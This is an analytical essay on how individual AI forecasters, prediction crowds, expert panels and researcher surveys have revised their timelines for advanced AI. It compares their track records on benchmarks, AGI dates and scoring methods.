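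He also doubted the staff reports. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that AI made them up to twelve times as fast. His earlier article had shown that a sevenfold speed-up would be enough to explain METR's result, but he calculated that a speed-up that large would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues rather than return to an older AI. Tadepalli converts that into a speed-up of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast, though he expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

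These objections matter for honesty because the forecast could have included them. The team published five days after METR and warned that its post might contain errors because it wanted to get the news out. Tadepalli took another twelve days and moved away from his first endorsement. Forecasters who publish at once give readers an early signal but have less time to catch mistakes. The time-averaged score would reward them only if their first reaction is roughly right.

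Mowshowitz took a position between them. He thought the direction was correct, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worried that some people were treating the fastest case as the baseline. He also complained that many of the revisions only corrected old mistakes. People should have believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, he wrote, without waiting for METR to confirm it. On that account, forecasters revised their timelines together because they had all been waiting for the same confirmation.

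The team's latest statement came on 27 November, when Kokotajlo said in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) that full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not" in 2027, and might come in 2028 or 2029. The podcast's own introduction shortened this to the claim that he expects superintelligence next year, omitting the probability.

### Other forecasters with dated records

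Ajeya Cotra published an influential report in 2020 that estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, using comparisons with brains and evolution. Her median forecast for its arrival was about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15% to about 35%. One of her reasons was that she had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative, so part of her revision was again a change of milestone. Lifland names her revision as a possible influence on his own move to 2038.

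Cotra's recent forecasts are easier to check. On 14 January 2026 she predicted METR's longest time horizon at the end of the year. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by December. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40. Seven weeks later, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative, with ten months left.

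Going from five hours to 24 takes about 2.3 doublings, and the new AI had covered more than half of them in two and a half months. Still, METR's 95% interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours, wider than Cotra's range for December. She said she didn't take the exact number literally, and revised because the direction was clear. Her post also shows a benefit of short-term forecasts. A median of 2040 would not have looked wrong in March, so she would have learned nothing from it. By then she had joined METR, which gave her a closer view of the measurements but made her a less independent judge of them.

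In November 2023, Cotra and Kokotajlo compared forecasts with Ege Erdil, another AI researcher. Kokotajlo's median for when AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs was four years away, Cotra's was thirteen and Erdil's was forty. Three years later, Erdil said on Patel's podcast that his median for full automation, which is at least as hard, was 2040, more than twenty years earlier than his 2023 forecast for remote jobs. Kokotajlo's date has hardly moved over the same period.

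Erdil gives a software-driven explosion in AI progress only a 10–20% chance over the next three years, against more than 50% for Kokotajlo, and he defended that gap directly to Kokotajlo. This makes it hard to conclude that he was anchored and has now joined the crowd. His median was also more distant to begin with, so fast progress should have moved it further than one that was already close. His employer, Google DeepMind, builds frontier AI, while Kokotajlo campaigns to slow it down, so both have a stake in the question. Erdil also expects that in 2027 AI will beat any video game sold on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Those predictions can be checked within about a year, which will help show how well his reasoning works at short range.

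In a June 2025 essay, Patel argued that an AI able to learn on the job, as people do, might quickly become a superintelligence (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He expected companies to release a broken early version first and improve it gradually. By November 2026, Mowshowitz was reporting that Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Because Patel had identified on-the-job learning as the obstacle, readers can check whether AI has become better at it. If it has, his update is consistent with his earlier argument. Otherwise he needs a new reason, and one possibility is the influence of the people around him.

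Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, is at the other extreme and has kept the same date for decades. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he predicted that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and he repeated the date in books published in 2005 and 2024. The date seemed extremely early in 1999, but some forecasters now consider it late.

Kurzweil has kept the same date for AGI since 1999, which is compatible with either anchoring or a good deal of updating. For someone who thinks AGI is equally likely every year, a median 30 years away implies a chance of about 2% a year, and a median three years away implies about 21%. Kurzweil could have raised his estimate by that much without changing the date, or he could have ignored all the news in that time. He publishes a year with a story about exponential growth in computing, and the year alone does not show whether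 he updated. The date would look like foresight in both cases if it turned out to be right.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a long-standing sceptic about fast progress, set up his forecasts to prevent this ambiguity. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. Each January he checks the original predictions against events instead of replacing them. His review schedule is the strictest of any forecaster here, and it makes selective memory very difficult.

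Each January, Brooks grades the predictions he made in 2018, so readers learn how good his judgement was then but not how well he has responded to news since. Many of his entries say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction is wrong if the event happens before that year, but it can't be wrong because the event happens late. A sceptic who makes predictions this way can get a good mark every January while progress is slow, and can lose the whole entry in a single year. If Brooks gave a probability for each date, and added a new one each January beside the old, readers could score his judgement and his revisions separately.

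## AI forecasts by panels, surveys and crowds

Kokotajlo and Brooks personally answer for their past forecasts, but members of a large group mostly don't, because readers see the group's median and rarely check what any one member predicted before. Groups also differ in whether anyone scores their forecasts and when they revisit them. Five groups have forecast AI often enough, or long enough ago, to be worth comparing.

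| Group | Who forecasts | What they answer for | When they look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus's AGI questions | Anyone; about 1,800 people so far | A time-averaged score, once the question resolves | Whenever they like |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 80 superforecasters and 89 experts | Accuracy, persuasive reasoning and predicting other forecasters | During four months of debate, then never |
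| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, from 2025 | About 340 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public | Questions worded so that someone can score them later | Monthly waves, mostly with new questions |
| Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024 | 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023 | Nothing | Never; each round is a fresh sample |
| AI Digest's yearly survey | 421 people for 2025 | A place on a leaderboard after the year ends | Once a year |

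### The crowd's date for AGI

Metaculus asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system and, separately, the first general one. For the weak version, a single system has to pass tests that include a text conversation with human judges and an old Atari game. The general version adds physical work, such as assembling a model car. Forecasters enter a probability distribution over dates, which they can change on any day.

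The early medians in this table come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the later ones from Metaculus itself.

| When | Crowd's median for weakly general AI | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | About 31 years |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 2.5 years |
| Early 2026 | June 2028 | A little over 2 years |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | A little over 1 year |

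The crowd's move from 2051 to 2026 is larger than any revision by Kokotajlo or Lifland. Changes of definition explain less of this move than of Kokotajlo's early record, because the crowd was answering one standing question. Definitions still matter when people quote the result. In mid-2026 the crowd's median for the stronger version of the question was November 2030, more than three years after its median for the weak one. A journalist who quoted the weak date one year and the strong date the next would report a delay that no forecaster had made. The Decoder's headline left out the word "weak".

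January 2026, the crowd's earlier median date, passed without a weakly general system. That is weak evidence against the crowd, since an event with a 50% chance fails to happen half the time. Between July 2023 and early 2026, the crowd moved its median about two and a half years later. Roughly the same amount of time had passed, so the forecast date for weakly general AI stayed a little over two years away. The forecaster with a constant 10% chance of AGI each year behaves the same way. From the median alone, we can't tell whether the crowd was updating correctly on the fact that no such system had arrived or giving too little weight to the other abilities AI had gained in those years.

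The change within 2026 looks less like drift. The median moved almost ten months closer. The date by which the crowd gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving moved only seven weeks, from 11 November to 23 September 2026, but the date for a 75% chance moved more than two years, from March 2032 to November 2029. The crowd had mostly become surer that weakly general AI would arrive before the 2030s.

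Those figures also allow a test for crowd inertia. By mid-2026 the crowd gave a one-in-four chance that a weakly general system would arrive before 23 September. Once that date had passed with no system, a sound forecaster who had learned nothing else would rule out the earlier dates and scale up the remaining probabilities in proportion. The old 62.5% point would become the new median, around October 2028 if the probability is spread evenly between the old median and the old upper quartile. A crowd median still at September 2027 in the last week of September 2026 would mean that either new evidence had brought the expected date forward by about a year or many forecasters had not returned to the question. Anyone with the question's daily history could run this check as each quartile passes.

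About 1,800 people have forecast the weak question, but that total doesn't show how many have looked at their forecast this year. Copying can slow changes in a crowd's median, though Metaculus limits this by giving recent forecasts more weight. AI programs may soon speed those changes up. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 AI programs held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament. A program can revise every question every day with almost no effort, so it has hardly any inaction band. De Neufville works with a company that builds such programs, but the leaderboard is public.

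EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. The analysis found that crowd probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. Because the forecasts ran from hours to years ahead, their accuracy gives some reason to trust the crowd's forecast of September 2027, but much less reason to have trusted its earlier forecast of 2051.

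### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was built around debate instead of a standing question. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 and asked 169 people about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, describes four stages of deliberation, with rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that persuaded others. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for outcomes too distant to score directly.

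The two groups hardly converged, and the organisers concluded that neither had materially changed the other's views. Their 2023 report put the median AI expert's chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster's at about 0.4%. Ignorance of the other group's opinion can't have been the reason, since the tournament paid people to predict it. The incentives may have contributed, because forecasters could earn a reward for changing a colleague's mind but nothing extra for changing their own. A forecaster who ignores a good argument on a question about 2100 also faces no early penalty.

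The participants did not move toward the middle during four months of discussion with others who disagreed with them by a factor of about eight, which counts against herding.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned AI: scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts), and whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

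| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters by more. All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so multiplying their probabilities as though they were independent would be wrong. Even counted as one shared surprise, the miss was substantial, because a forecaster's probability that all four would happen can't exceed their probability for the least likely one. Someone with the superforecasters' typical numbers therefore gave the whole set at most a 2.3% chance, and someone with the experts' typical numbers at most 8.6%.

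The tournament's forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be removing far more carbon dioxide from the air. Superforecasters forecast 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide removed, climate experts forecast 0.60 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both AI and climate technology, experts in the field expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. I would not read the table as proof that AI experts have better judgment about AI, because experts may simply be more optimistic about their own subject.

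Superforecasters may also have stayed too close to the status quo on AI because they had learned to do so from questions on other subjects, where it usually scores well. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly.

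The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports as a main finding that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, which makes it hard to use short-term scores to choose between long-term forecasts.

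The tournament scheduled no forecast updates after October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, and any participant who followed the news would surely have raised their Olympiad forecast long before July 2025. The 2.3% therefore shows what superforecasters believed in 2022, not whether they were slow to update. The same limit will apply in 2030, when the institute grades another batch of questions, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

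### A panel that meets every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's next project does survey the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and others, beginning in summer 2025. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the surveys will continue for three years.

Most waves of the monthly survey ask new questions, so it does not collect monthly revisions of the same forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* summarises the tenth wave, which asked about disease, life expectancy, economic growth and life satisfaction. The institute did not repeat a question from the opening wave until the eighth, in April and May 2026, so the interval between check-ins on that question was nine months.

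The question was how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the average expected level in the two waves.

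| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The average changes were small, but many people changed their forecasts a good deal. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. That is about 40 large rises and 29 large falls, a difference that chance could easily produce. One level is the distance from electricity to agriculture, so about a quarter of the panel made very large revisions in nine months, in both directions. Some of this must be noise, because people who spread probabilities over ten levels without seeing their last answer will not reproduce it exactly, even if their view hasn't changed.

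Superforecasters moved twice as far as experts and closed about half the gap between the two groups. Four months of organised argument in 2022 had narrowed the gap much less. The questions were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that AI news moved superforecasters more than AI experts' arguments did. Since the institute publishes each wave's results, some superforecasters may also have seen what the experts thought.

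The same wave gives early evidence on whether the panel still underestimates AI. Participants forecast the longest METR time horizon by the end of 2026, this time for tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record could still rise in the nearly eight months left in the year.

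The experts' forecast is close to what the long-run trend would give. At the older rate Greenblatt cited, a doubling about every 210 days, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would grow to about 3.5 hours by the end of December. At the four-month doubling Kokotajlo was using in April, it would grow to about 6.4 hours. Both rates come from the 50% horizon, so they are only a rough guide to the 80% one. The panel seems to have extended the old trend and given little weight to signs that it had steepened.

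Its longer forecast was even more cautious. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours around 2030. Growing from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December requires a doubling every seven months, but growing from 3.4 to eight by 2030 requires only one and a quarter doublings in three years or more, or well over two years per doubling. The experts may have had reasons to expect such a slowdown, or they may have based their December answer on the trend and their 2030 answer on a general feeling that eight hours is a lot.

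An earlier wave asked when AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting skill. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the institute's February summary gave a very different account from the full report. De Neufville reports that by July the institute had announced that AI agents were probably level with skilled human forecasters. A panel needs questions that resolve this quickly if its members are to learn from their errors.

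### Forecasting the panel instead of the world

Some of the panel's questions can't be settled by an outside fact, so the institute settles them by asking the panel later. One described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would choose each scenario. Readers took the answers as probabilities for each scenario, an error the blogger titotal explained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

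Even a perfect forecaster's probability of rapid progress can differ from the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid". Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 10% chance. They expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. Their honest answer to the panel's question is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or 21.5%, more than double their probability. titotal also suspected that many respondents had misread a long and complicated question. The institute corrected its wording, but said that the format made the question scoreable and that the main findings stood.

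The panel's AGI question also depends on the panel's own opinion. It asked for the chance that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year if that happens. To count as AGI, AI had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of economically useful non-physical tasks in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance, with median years of 2050 and 2047 respectively. If an expert thinks colleagues will be slow to concede that AGI has arrived, their honest answer is a later year than the one in which they expect it to arrive.

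The experts' median of 2050 is also conditional on the event happening at all. With an 80% chance that it does, the unconditional median is the date when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. The experts put the 50% point at 2050 and the 75% point at 2065, so their unconditional median is nearer 2057. Comparing 2050 with Metaculus's November 2030 would mix different definitions, different people and different kinds of median.

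### Fresh samples of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025, its *FAQ* listed the 2024 results as coming soon. Respondents answer anonymously in about 15 minutes, and the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked respondents only for their "current best guesses". Because answers are anonymous and each round uses a new sample, respondents have no public forecast to defend. Nobody scores their answers, so they also have no reward for accuracy.

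The questions stay almost the same from round to round, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes. These are the dates by which the combined forecast reaches 50%, from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*:

| Round | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | Machines better and cheaper than people in every occupation |
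|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

For tasks, the median date moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then thirteen years earlier in the little more than a year before the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. The thirteen-year jump exaggerates how much researchers changed their minds. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, the 2016 date implies about 1.5% a year, the 2022 date 1.9% and the 2023 date 2.8%. When a group thinks an event is decades away, one extra percentage point a year moves its median by more than a decade. Nearer forecasts moved much less. Of 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, the expected date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was one year earlier.

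The change is probably real. The 2023 sample was almost four times as large because AI Impacts added four publication venues, but researchers from the new venues held similar views to those from the old ones. Question wording made a bigger difference than the news did. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents three probabilities and asked for the years, and gave the other half three years and asked for the probabilities. The first group's median was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. AI Impacts used both versions in both rounds, so the wording can't explain the change between them, and even the 34-year figure was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

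The gap between the two columns is stranger. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, yet the researchers put the two events about seventy years apart. People who had worked out a view of AI's future would not separate them like that. Perhaps many were forming a view as they answered, and the questions about surgeons and truck drivers just before the question about all jobs made them think of physical, human work.

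The AI Impacts surveys show what AI researchers think when nothing depends on their answers. They can't show whether any individual updates honestly, because AI Impacts doesn't follow individuals. After ChatGPT, the researchers moved towards earlier dates, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and the Metaculus crowd had done over the preceding years. Because the survey respondents were anonymous, reputation can't be the only reason for the shift.

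The surveys also suggest that researchers don't always underestimate AI. Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later forecast dates in recent rounds, and some of the 2016 forecasts were too early. But in 2023, proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal was one of the few tasks that researchers gave AI less than an even chance of doing within ten years. By August 2026, de Neufville had written that AI was solving important open problems in mathematics.

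### One forecast in January

A yearly survey doesn't let forecasters revise their predictions, but it can score them quickly. At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress to the public, asked people to predict benchmark scores, company revenues, risk ratings and public opinion for the end of 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report 421 respondents in *AI 2025 Forecasts*. Lifland chose the scoring method and ruled on the outcomes, so he left himself off the leaderboard, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

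Metaculus put the same questions to its users, who could revise their forecasts during the year. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows the crowd's forecasts from when most of the questions were still open, and Epoch AI reports the survey's medians and the outcomes.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Survey median, start of year | Metaculus, during the year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.13 |
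| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 90.2% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 73.9% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 59.8% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $20.6bn | $30.4bn |

The chance to revise did not clearly make forecasts more accurate. Metaculus's crowd was closer to the outcomes than the survey on cybersecurity, computer use and revenue, but further off on the other three questions. Its forecasts were higher than the survey's on all six, as if people had concluded that AI was moving fast and raised everything, including forecasts that were already high enough. That does not look like inertia, but the Metaculus page had only 11 followers, so these may be the views of a handful of people.

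The survey also recorded a shift in forecasts, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. Before the announcement, the best score on FrontierMath was 2%, and OpenAI reported about 25% for o3. The median forecast of the 138 people who had already answered was so low that o3 passed it before 2025 began. According to Epoch AI, that median was roughly 30 points below the eventual result, and the median of the 275 people who answered afterwards was roughly 10 points above it. The survey's almost perfect 40% came from pooling a group that was much too low with a group that was somewhat too high.

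Epoch AI calls the later group's error slight over-updating. Part of the error may have come from the evidence rather than the forecasters' judgment. o3 scored 18.7% in Epoch AI's own test, so anyone extrapolating from 25% started too high. The before and after groups were also different people, so the data show how a crowd's view changes with news but not how any one forecaster revises.

Timing also affected the leaderboard. Kokotajlo ranked 41st of 413 overall but 8th of the 138 who answered before o3 was announced. A yearly survey that stays open for seven weeks rewards waiting, as does a spot score when forecasters know in advance when it will be taken.

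On average, the forecasters were well calibrated. Between 70% and 87% of their 80% ranges contained the right answer on every question except revenue, where only 58% did. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey materials used an outdated figure for OpenAI's revenue, from August 2024. With an up-to-date figure, people who expected revenue to triple would have said $19.2 billion, which is still far too low.

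Respondents underestimated biological risk as well. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", and it did. The definition behind this forecast changed when OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025. In May the organisers expected to void the question, but by the final grading they had counted it as a Yes.

The respondents were mostly junior people with short timelines, and half of them expected AI to beat people at every task by 2030. Those whose median forecast for this was 2030 or earlier scored about the same as those with later medians, and slightly worse if anything, although chance could explain the difference. This undercuts the inference, which the AI Futures Project describes as naive, that AI is on track for 2030 because the respondents' benchmark forecasts were about right. The persuasion tournament also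 found no connection between near-term accuracy and long-term views.

The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has kept a longer record of the same kind. It has graded 59 of its predictions since 2018 and counts 53% as correct. The predictions carry no probabilities, so this figure depends as much on how bold they were as on the writers' skill. A forecaster who predicts only near-certainties could reach 95%.

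### What the schedule can explain

None of these groups assigned people to a schedule at random. Their median dates for roughly human-level AI, collected over a little more than two and a half years, ranged from 2030 to 2050, and the schedules had little to do with that spread. The AI Digest recruited through its newsletter and social media, and 90% of its respondents expected AI better than people at every task by 2040. The institute recruited established experts from many fields, who gave a 25% chance that AI would reach a milestone by 2039 that their own colleagues would have to certify. People who revise continuously on Metaculus gave the same date as people who answered the AI Digest once. Both groups probably took part because they were interested in AI, which explains their shared date better than anything in the design.

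Jumps at check-in dates are almost impossible to find in these records, because finding one requires forecasts made between check-ins. The researcher surveys have none, so their thirteen-year move could have happened in the week ChatGPT came out or a little each month. The expert panel has only one repeated question, and so only one interval. The AI Digest's responses before and after o3 do show a jump at a piece of news. The institute could make the same comparison with its METR question by separating answers received before 8 May from those received after.

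Systematic underestimation is easier to test because the test needs only outcomes. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated all four AI results. The AI Digest's respondents, answering two years later and with much shorter timelines, underestimated three of six quantities, overestimated one and were close on two. Actual results nearly passed the expert panel's December 2026 forecast within weeks. By contrast, Metaculus's crowd expected a weakly general system by January 2026, and researchers in 2016 gave dates for many tasks that later researchers thought too early. Forecasters tended to underestimate AI when predicting benchmark scores and revenue, but the errors were smaller among those who already expected fast progress.

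That pattern doesn't show that forecasters are reluctant to update. Someone can underestimate AI at every check-in because they revise too little each time, or because each new advance was surprising given the evidence they had. Telling these apart requires asking the same people the same question several times before it resolves. Only the expert panel could do this soon. It already surveys about 400 experts and superforecasters every month, and it could ask half of them for the same METR forecast in each wave and the other half only twice a year.
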